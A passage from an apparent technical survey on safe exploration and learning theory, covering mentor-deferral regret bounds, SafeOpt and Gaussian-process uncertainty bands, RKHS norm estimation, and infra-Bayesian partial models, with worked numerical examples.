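The proof divides a single feature, with values from 0 to 1, into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. The wrong action then has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and is wrong in about half of them. It therefore makes about 450,000 risky choices,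 and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

### When the mentor's policy is simple enough

This proof needs a mentor whose choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. The positive result assumes that the designers know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple by one of two measures.

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations to which the policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, a class might contain the policies "brake above speed c", for every c between 0 and 100. At speed 50, some of these policies brake and others don't. But any policy that brakes at one speed also brakes at every higher speed, so none brakes at 30 and not at 60, and the VC dimension is 1.

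The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner by choosing the situations one at a time. For 1,000 policies it is at most 9, because a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. For the braking policies it is infinite, because the adversary can keep asking about the middle of the range where c could still lie (a speed of 50, then 25 or 75, and so on) and declare the learner wrong each time.

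A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the theorem, and so is a finite VC dimension if the inputs are also smooth, meaning that no small region of situations can be too probable. In the braking example, smoothness prevents the adversary from aiming at an ever narrower range of speeds.

The algorithm gives each policy a weight, after replacing an infinite class by a finite approximation. It then repeats the following steps:

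1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights.
3. It takes the action that this policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it defers.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each mistake. With one feature and a million steps, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes and requires a match to within 0.0001. With L = 1, these mistakes together add about 1% to the probability of a catastrophe, ignoring constants and logarithms.

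With more features, the agent needs far more examples to have one near every situation it might meet. Ten examples can cover a single feature at intervals of 0.1, but ten features need 10¹⁰ examples. Over T steps, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million steps, and again without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Features | Regret | Steps at which the agent defers | Steps needed to divide regret by ten |
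|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) = 0.01 | 10% | 1,000 times as many |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) ≈ 0.52 | 72% | 10²¹ times as many |
| 100 | T^(−1/201) ≈ 0.93 | 97% | 10²⁰¹ times as many |

The guarantee is therefore practical only if a few features can describe when the mentor's choices carry over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues do not require the designers to identify these features, but the agent must be able to measure how similar two situations are.

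### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues let the agent's actions determine its later situations, which may include traps. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, but each then follows its own path. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it falls further behind at every later step. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, the 2025 result allows infinitely many states.

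The proof divides the regret into two parts. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.80 per step on its own path, the mentor's actions would earn 0.75 in the states the agent reaches, and the agent earns 0.74. The agent loses 0.05 because it is in worse states and 0.01 because it chooses worse actions. To bound the first part, Plaut and colleagues treat any departure from the state the mentor's action would have led to as a possible catastrophe. Their bound on the total risk of catastrophe then limits how far the agent's path can diverge from the mentor's.

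Over T steps with n features, the total regret and the number of deferrals both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per step over a million steps is about 3% of the maximum reward with one feature and 53% with ten.

The extension needs a stronger form of local generalisation, which also covers the states that actions lead to. Wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, the two actions must have nearly the same effects. Suppose a robot's mentor steers left if an obstacle is less than two metres away and right otherwise, and the robot moves exactly as told. The situations at 1.999 and 2.001 metres are almost identical, but the mentor's two choices lead to different states with certainty, so no value of L satisfies the assumption.

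### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor. Their agent has no mentor. It can either abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The agent knows that committing gives a positive reward in one familiar situation, and Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing changes smoothly as situations become less familiar.

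Proofs show that caution is necessary but has limits. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. But if all situations are very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether committing is beneficial, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero.

Their algorithm abstains when a situation is more than about ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that distance is about 14. It divides the remaining region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results there show that committing is harmful. If situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero, though slowly when there are many features.

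This agent still learns by causing harm, with losses of up to roughly 14L at a time. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss in their model becomes tolerable if the agent runs for long enough, so the model contains no true traps. The agent also needs an option that is always safe. A surgical robot may be able to stop before the first incision, but a car in the fast lane cannot safely do nothing.

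### Situations the agent has created

The theorems that use a mentor compare the agent with that mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all in applications where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

Even a mentor with a perfect record may fail in situations the agent created. Suppose an AI surgeon cuts an artery and then defers to a human surgeon, who has never lost a patient but cannot save this one. In the 2024 model, the cut may have a payoff of 1, because the patient is still alive when that step ends. The death then counts equally against the agent and the mentor, so the agent has no regret.

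The 2025 extension corrects this by comparing the agent with a mentor who operated from the start. It also limits how often the mentor has to take over in situations that only the agent would have reached. The theorems about the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent give no comparable protection.

The mentor may also change. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, and the imitator's limit on disasters relies on the mentor behaving the same way whether or not the agent chose the earlier actions. A driver who has not touched the wheel for an hour may be slower to notice a cyclist than one who has been driving all along. If so, the driver's record behind the wheel is weak evidence of how safe the driver is as a backup.

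### Answers in time

In every model with a mentor, the environment pauses until the mentor chooses. An agent that makes ten decisions per second would take about 28 hours to complete a million steps. By the formulas in the table, it would defer to the mentor during that time about once per second with one feature and seven times per second with ten, and no person could keep up with either rate for a day.

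If the agent can safely pause, a slow answer from the mentor only delays the agent's work. Otherwise, the mentor may have to be a program, such as a simple backup controller. A program is easier to inspect than a person and more likely to belong to a small known class of policies. But it may be less able to handle the unfamiliar situations in which the agent most needs help.

### Knowing when to ask

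A safe and quick mentor can't help an agent that doesn't ask. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. If an agent meets 100,000 unfamiliar situations and its detector misses one in 1,000, it acts about 100 times without asking, and the theorem doesn't limit the harm from those actions.

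There is some limited evidence on how well current AI models recognise what they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test, originally of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, that lets a model decline to answer. One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines the other 200, its rate is 50%.

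The model that answers the most questions correctly is not always the one that guesses least. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Three other models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 1%, 12% and 13%, so Claude Fable 5.1 guessed on at least about 13% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

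These figures do not measure how often an agent would fail to ask for help, because declining to name a date is a different task from noticing that an action might be dangerous, and the test has no mentor. A low rate also doesn't prove good judgement. The model with the 1% rate, MiniCPM5-1B, is very small, and a model can get a low rate by declining almost every question it would get wrong, along with many it could have answered. An agent that behaved like this would rarely act without the help it needed, but it would take up much more of its mentor's time.

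## Assuming that safety varies smoothly

Plaut and colleagues assume that a mentor's advice about one situation is nearly right in similar ones. Many researchers in robotics and medicine similarly assume that slightly different actions are about equally safe. An agent can then explore in small steps from an action its designers know to be safe, without a mentor. The model class contains only functions that change no faster than a limit the designers must choose.

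### Working outwards from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presented SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a device while trying never to test an unsafe one. Suppose a doctor is adjusting the current of a spinal stimulator. An unknown function f gives the patient's comfort at each current x, and a current is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. Each test gives a noisy measurement of f(x). The doctor knows at least one safe current to start from and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that f can change per unit of current.

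SafeOpt repeats three steps:

1. It uses the measurements so far to calculate a confidence band, which gives a lower and an upper limit for f at every setting.
2. It certifies a new setting as safe if the lower limit at some certified setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is still at least h.
3. It considers the certified settings that might be the best or might help to certify others, and tests the one where the band is widest.

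If the threshold is 0, the lower limit at 5 milliamps is 0.6 and L is 0.2 per milliamp, SafeOpt certifies every current from 2 to 8 milliamps. After a test at 8 milliamps, it may certify higher currents.

According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ every test is safe, and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach in this way. If a better setting lies beyond an unsafe range, SafeOpt will not find it.

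Sui and colleagues also tried SafeOpt on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries. It safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose an unsafe one. But Sui and colleagues had based their assumptions about smoothness on records of 351 stimulations, and a doctor with a new kind of device would have no such records.

A doctor can switch to any certified current at any time, but a robot has to travel between places and may get stuck. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore added two conditions in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, accepts a state it has certified as safe only if the robot can reach it in one step from the states already accepted and return to those states through certified ones. Moldovan and Abbeel also required a way back,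 but SafeMDP's task is easier because the robot knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on real elevation data from Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, or 58 centimetres per metre, but SafeMDP used a stricter limit of 25°, or 47 centimetres. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slopes eventually attempted an unsafe move. The safety theorem did not cover SafeMDP's run, because Turchetta and colleagues had tuned the smoothness assumptions and used a narrower band than the theorem requires.

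### The width of the band

Both algorithms calculate their bands with a Gaussian process. After t measurements, the process gives a prediction for f(x) and a standard deviation σ_t(x), which is small near the measured settings and larger further away. It needs a kernel, a formula for how similar the values of f should be at any two settings.

The band extends equally far above and below the prediction. With ten measurements and plausible values for the other quantities (γ = 3 and δ = 0.05 in the notation below), the formula that Sui and colleagues used makes the half-width about 366 standard deviations, far too wide to certify anything useful. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much tighter bound, which has become the usual one:

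half-width = (B + R√(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) × σ_t(x)

- R limits the noise, whose extreme values must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about f, according to the Gaussian process. It is larger for kernels that allow rougher functions.
- δ is the acceptable probability that f ever leaves the band at any setting.
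- B is an upper bound on the norm of f.

The norm is a number that is large for functions that take very high or low values, or that change a lot between settings with high similarity under the kernel. Suppose the kernel gives two settings a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical. A function that equals 1 at both settings has a norm of at least 1.03, while one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.5.

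The designers' choice of B determines the model class, which contains every function with a norm of at most B. The theorem requires the true function f to be in this class, so it assumes a form of realisability. It doesn't need to assign f a prior weight, because it treats f as fixed and δ bounds only the probability of misleading noise. Reducing δ therefore doesn't restore the guarantee if B is too small.

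Suppose σ_t(x) is 0.2 and the noise term in the brackets is 0.5. With B = 1, the half-width is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. With B = 3, it is 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the Gaussian process predicts that a new setting is 0.4 above the safety threshold, the lower limit is 0.1 above the threshold with B = 1 and 0.3 below it with B = 3. The agent therefore tests this setting only if its designers chose the smaller bound. If they did but the true norm is 3, the setting may be unsafe, and the algorithm cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation.

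By comparison, δ has little effect. With γ_t = 3 and B = 1, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 increases the half-width only from 0.30 to about 0.34.

### Experiments with wrong assumptions

In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested what happens when the kernel is wrong. They generated 50 artificial functions and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements. When the Gaussian process used the correct kernel, the uncertainty band contained the whole function every time.

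They then gave the Gaussian process a length-scale of 0.5 when the true one was 0.2. The length-scale is the distance over which function values remain similar under a kernel, so the modelled functions were now smoother than the real ones. With δ = 0.1, the band's failure rate exceeded the theorem's limit for 2 of the 50 functions. This rose to 6, 12 and 13 functions with δ = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. A length-scale that was too short caused no failures.

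The failures appeared with only one of two methods of generating test functions. With the standard method, which adds up randomly chosen kernel functions, Fiedler and colleagues found no function for which the band failed too often. A safety test can therefore miss a problem because its artificial functions are too easy.

They also proved a version of the theorem that allows for some error in the kernel. This version's band contained every function in every repetition, but it was about 95 units wide on average, even though the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.5.

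In practice, many researchers simply set the half-width to two, three or four standard deviations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of relied on such a rule of thumb, which invalidates the theorem. They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions, all with a norm of 10. For each function they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with different noise, for 20 steps per run:

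| Choice of band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum. Since δ was 0.01, the theorem limited unsafe runs to at most 1%. With B = 2.5, SafeOpt met this limit on average, but its rate of unsafe runs on the worst function was more than 13 times the limit. Someone with a single device can't rely on the average, because they can't know whether their device's function is one of the bad ones.

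The table also shows why people don't simply choose a very large B. Even with the correct value, SafeOpt could not certify any new setting in 30% of runs, and doubling B raised this to 68%. Fiedler and colleagues add that users would not know which value counts as very large. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, but none of these turns an engineer's ordinary knowledge of a machine into a number for B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a number.

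### Using only a limit on the slope

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues proposed an alternative called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which does not need B for safety. Its users supply the slope limit L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After measuring a value y, LoSBO certifies every setting for which

y − E − L × distance ≥ h

If the threshold is 0, y is 0.9, E is 0.1 and L is 0.2 per milliamp, LoSBO certifies currents within 4 milliamps of the measured setting. This is because the true value at that setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance. If L and E are correct, every test is certain to be safe.

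LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which certified setting to test next. A bad kernel can make the search inefficient but cannot make it unsafe, so users can adjust the band freely. In the experiment with 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and its performance of 90.9% was better than SafeOpt's with the correct B.

These results depend on a correct L, which Fiedler and colleagues obtained by measuring the steepest slope of each test function and adding 10%. A real user can't do this, because the function is unknown. If the true slope limit in the example were 0.4 per milliamp, currents more than 2 milliamps away could be unsafe. One good reason to prefer LoSBO is that engineers may well have a better idea of how quickly a machine responds to a change in its settings than of an abstract norm. But L is still an assumption about the model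 class, and so is E, since normally distributed noise has no maximum.

### Why measurements cannot confirm the bound

Measurements can show that B is too small. For any set of exact measurements, there is one function with the smallest norm that passes through all of them, and a computer can calculate that norm. The true function's norm is at least as large. So if the smallest norm is 4, the designers know that B = 3 is too small.

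The same calculation gives no upper bound, because the true function may do something else between the measurements. Suppose the smallest-norm function has a norm of 0.8 and is 0.4 above the safety threshold at an untested setting, where σ is 0.2. Another function passes through exactly the same measurements but falls to the threshold at that setting. The smallest norm that allows this is

√(0.8² + (0.4/0.2)²) ≈ 2.15

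The designers rule out this fall with B = 1, but with B = 3 they have to allow for it and for a somewhat deeper one. The measurements fit both functions perfectly. Testing the setting would show which function is correct, but the agent needs to know that the setting is safe before testing it.

More measurements reduce σ, so a hidden fall of the same depth requires a larger norm. If σ were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the second function would need a norm of about 20. Dense data can therefore make a dangerous fall implausible only to someone who already believes that a norm of 20 is implausible. The slope limit L must also be assumed, because the steepest slope between measured points is only a lower bound on the steepest slope anywhere.

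### Estimating the norm anyway

Some researchers add assumptions that let them estimate B from data. *PACSBO*, by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), proposed a safe optimisation algorithm that does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), developed the idea further. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms and chooses a value of B near the top of the range.

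With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that this B is too small at most 10% of the time. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too small for two. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on f, and that in practice nobody can sample from the true distribution. Their 200 test functions were sums of randomly chosen kernel functions, the kind that failed to reveal any problem in the 2021 experiment on wrong kernels. The low failure rate is encouraging for functions of that kind but weak evidence about a machine that behaves differently.

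Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead measure a function on finer and finer grids and track the smallest norm that fits the data. For functions that are somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory predicts how this number approaches the true norm, so they can fit a curve and extrapolate. They could calculate the true norm exactly in 16 test cases. Their estimated upper bound was at least that high in 15 of them and slightly too low in the other (4.49873, when the true norm was 4.49880).

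This accuracy is impressive, but the method requires exact measurements at any point, including points that might be unsafe. It suits engineers who want to replace a slow controller with a faster approximation, since they can query the slow controller on a computer without risk. A robot that is still finding out which settings are dangerous cannot use it. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of settings. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 81 points in each of two dimensions, or 6,561 in total, and the same spacing in six dimensions would require about 280 billion. They describe the method as partly heuristic, because the theory concerns the limit of ever finer grids and any real grid is finite.

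Other recent work still takes the norm as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, allows more kinds of noise but assumes that the user knows the norm of every function involved.

### Failures without warning

Turchetta and colleagues point out that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge if, for example, safety can change discontinuously. With the usual kernels, a function that jumps has no finite norm, so no choice of B would include it. A very steep but continuous fall has a finite norm, but it may be far larger than one would estimate from the safe region.

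Tokmak and colleagues expect such steep changes in unsafe regions, and give an example. A machine's distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step. If a is 0.9999, the distance shrinks to almost nothing over 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold. An agent that has tested only values of a well below 1, where the machine behaves predictably, would greatly underestimate how steeply the final distance changes with a near 1.

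The algorithm estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, so that a sharp change far away does not make it too cautious near those settings. This is reasonable as long as the change does not begin inside one of those regions.

If safety varies smoothly, the sudden disaster that a worst-case copy predicts cannot happen close to actions SafeOpt has already tested. SafeOpt relies on this assumption to try actions that nobody has taken. It can therefore discover things that the pessimistic agent would leave to its mentor, but it is unprotected if the assumption is false.

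The assumption can be more or less plausible depending on what the agent measures. Suppose a robot crossing a frozen lake measures how far the ice bends under its weight. The bending may increase only slightly from one step to the next until the ice breaks. If the robot measures the thickness of the ice instead, it may get a gradual warning, since thickness often changes slowly from place to place. But the designers can choose thickness only if they already know that thin ice is the danger.

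## Models that describe only part of the environment

A robot crossing a frozen lake needs a good model of the ice, but it may not need to model the skaters around it. But each of a Bayesian agent's models gives a probability to everything the agent could observe, so a model that is right about the ice and wrong about the skaters is false. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows models that leave out the skaters.

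In this theory, a model is a set of environments that share some property, and the agent judges each plan by its expected result in the worst environment in the set. Realisability then requires only that the true environment μ lie in one of the sets. Economists had already used sets of probability distributions this way, calling the approach imprecise probability, and Kosoy and Appel applied it to agents that learn by acting.

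### A rule for every second digit

Suppose an agent observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which every even-numbered digit is 0, but no program can predict the odd-numbered digits. Kosoy discussed a sequence like this in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. A partial model of the sequence is the set of all probability distributions under which every even-numbered digit is certain to be 0.

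The lower expectation of a reward is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. A ticket that is worth 1 point if the fourth digit is 0 has a lower expectation of 1. A ticket that is worth 1 point if the third digit is 1 has a lower expectation of 0, because some distributions in the set rule out a 1 there. A ticket that is worth 1 point if the third digit is 0 also has a lower expectation of 0, because other distributions rule out a 0. The last two tickets together are certain to be worth 1 point, so their expected values under any single distribution must add up to 1, and no single distribution could give both of them an expected value of 0.

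A Bayesian could instead average over the set, for example by treating each odd digit as a fair coin toss. Kosoy objects that any average gives the agent definite predictions about digits it knows nothing about. Later, in AXRP episode 14 (2022), Kosoy also mentioned a technical problem with averaging when the space has infinitely many dimensions.

The rival from the earlier example, who always produces the digit the agent considers less likely, could exploit the agent's predictions. A Bayesian agent gives one of the two values a probability of at least ½, so it would expect to profit from buying a ticket on that value for 0.4 points. If the rival controls the odd digits, every ticket on them loses, and 1,000 tickets cost the agent 400 points. An agent that uses only the partial model buys none, since each purchase has a lower expectation of −0.4. The partial model is also true in the rival's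 world, and no Bayesian agent can have that world in its class.

Kosoy traces the difficulty to computation. A Bayesian agent on a limited computer can use only models simple enough to compute, so it is certain that the whole world is that simple. A partial model describes only part of the world, so only that part has to be simple enough to compute.

The agent can assign prior weights to several partial models. The value of a plan is then the weighted average of its lower expectations under each model. If the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to "even digits are 0" and 0.4 to "even digits are 1", a ticket on the fourth digit being 0 is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 points.

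Partial models could help with the delivery robot, whose more accurate model of punctuality was wrong about injuries. Suppose two models put the risk of injury per trip at one in 1,000 and one in a million, and neither predicts punctuality. After 1,000 trips with one injury, the evidence favours the first model, the correct one, by a factor of about 370. The wrong model no longer gains support by predicting punctuality well. However, someone has to decide to leave punctuality out of the models.

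### Keeping to a plan

An obvious way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member and then take the worst case again. This can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a courier robot works for one day, which is dry or wet with probability ½ each. On a wet day it must choose a route. Its set contains two environments, with these rewards:

| | Dry day | Wet day, long route | Wet day, short route |
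|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Environment B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Before the robot knows the weather, the long route has an expected reward of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55 in A and ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.45 in B. The short route has an expected reward of 0.70 in A and 0.25 in B. The long route has the better worst case, so the robot plans to take it. If it then rains and the robot considers only the rewards for wet days, the worst case is 0.2 for the long route and 0.4 for the short one, so it switches to the short route.

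Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The scale, λ, records how probable the distribution made the observations so far. The offset, b, records the expected reward from possibilities that the observations have ruled out. The value of a plan is the lowest value in the set of

λ × expected reward + b

When the agent observes an event that a distribution gave probability p, it makes two changes:

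- It multiplies λ by p.
- It adds to b the old λ times (1 − p) times the expected reward if the event had not happened.

After the rain, both environments have a scale of ½. The offset is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. The long route is therefore worth ½ × 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.55 in A and ½ × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.45 in B. These are the same values as before the rain, so the robot keeps to its plan.

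A final step rescales everything so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. In this example, the step subtracts 0.05 from each offset and then doubles all the numbers. The worst case becomes 0.8 for the long route and 0.4 for the short one. If a set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

In effect, the robot gives weight to rewards from a dry day that never happened. It chose its plan for the guarantee of 0.45, and switching to the short route would reduce that guarantee to 0.25. Some people would still find the switch more reasonable.

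### A regret bound for partial models

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) contains the clearest results about learning with such models. The agent acts for T rounds. In each round it chooses an action, receives an observation and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 by a known formula. A model M assigns each action a set of probability distributions over observations. The model is true if, after every possible history, the actual distribution for every action lies in that action's set.

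Within these limits, the environment can change from round to round and react to anything the agent has done. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of the objects a household robot moves, but only a set of probabilities can describe the people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them.

The benchmark is the highest reward per round that any action guarantees under the model M. Regret over T rounds is T times this benchmark, minus the agent's expected total reward. If several models are true, the bound applies to each of them, including the one with the highest guarantee.

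The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. An estimator uses the history to predict the observations that would follow each action.
2. The algorithm looks for a random mix of actions with a particular property: if a model promises much more reward than the mix is predicted to earn, the mix should also produce data that can test the model.
3. It draws an action from this mix and observes the result.
4. It discards models that have been too far from the estimator's predictions in total.

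The distance is between the prediction and the nearest distribution in the model's set. If a model allows any chance of success between 60% and 100%, a prediction of 80% has distance zero, so a model doesn't lose credibility for leaving probabilities unspecified.

The main theorem states that, for every true model in the class, regret is at most

2T × d(ε) + α + 2Tδ

Here δ is the probability that the estimator's error exceeds its bounds. d(ε) is roughly the largest loss per round that a model can cause while its average squared distance from the predictions is at most ε². It measures how hard the class is to learn. ε is the square root of β/T, where β limits the estimator's total squared error, so ε shrinks as T grows.

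The term α limits the estimator's total overestimation of rewards. Sets need this separate term, although ordinary models don't. For example, suppose that under a true model, an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction fits the model perfectly but is still too optimistic.

For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator that works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's predictions are far from the set that model allows. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can keep profiting forever, which limits both kinds of error.

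With 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5, ε is about 0.0038 and α is about 5,400. If d(ε) were equal to ε, regret would be at most about 15,000 points, or 1.5% of the maximum reward. Under the same assumption, having a million models would raise the bound only to about 16,600. In harder classes, d(ε) is larger. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

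Appel and Kosoy also apply their method to robust Markov decision processes, in which each action has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, regret grows at most as H√(S³AT), apart from constants and logarithms. This bound requires that some environment allowed by the model keeps the expected total reward of an episode to at most 1. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives a regret of 0.1 per episode after 100 million episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T.

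### Distance terms and adversaries

Other researchers keep exact models and add a term to the regret bound for the distance between the true environment and the class. The bound then has roughly the form

(a term that grows more slowly than T) + c × distance × T

With c = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the second term is 10,000 points over a million steps. Such a bound is useful if the models are nearly right everywhere, but Appel and Kosoy point out that most such bounds need a good approximation in every state. If the household robot's model is off by 0.01 around furniture and by 0.5 around people, the distance is 0.5 and the extra term is 500,000 points. A partial model can describe the furniture precisely and leave the people's behavior unspecified, so its bound doesn't need this term. But its benchmark includes only the reward that the robot can guarantee however the people behave.

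Adversarial learning lets the environment change arbitrarily between rounds. It usually compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, which is a stricter benchmark than the guaranteed reward. Suppose one action's chance of yielding 1 point always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and another's between 0.4 and 0.8. If the actual chances are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, an agent that always chooses the second action averages 0.3 points less per round than the best action in hindsight, but has no regret against the guaranteed reward of 0.4.

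The stricter benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, is preferable when an agent can meet it, as in simple bandits. In some robust decision processes, however, regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length. This lower bound does not apply to Appel and Kosoy's weaker benchmark. Even where adversarial learning is feasible, it requires a simple and exact description of each round, such as a reward that is a linear function of the action.

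### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating creates no new corners. The agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in ordinary two-armed bandits when it used a single distribution instead of a larger set.

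Aryal and colleagues then used the two actions with chances of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, which could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second action, which can lose at most 0.3 per step compared with the better action. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain that each action's chance was at a particular end of its range. A Bayesian agent that always chooses the first action can lose 0.5 per step. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods because, as they acknowledge, an agent with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second action.

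Another test was Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to take the closed box alone. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the closed box earns 10q dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10q. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when q is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that value. The agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test did not require learning.

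The most informative experiment used two arms that give 1 point with probability 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the arm that gives points more often also sometimes makes the agent lose 1,000 points. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 steps. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but took the worst case over safe and risky worlds. The "greedy" Bayesian agents chose the action with the highest expected reward, and the other Bayesian agents used Thompson sampling.

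| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
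| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
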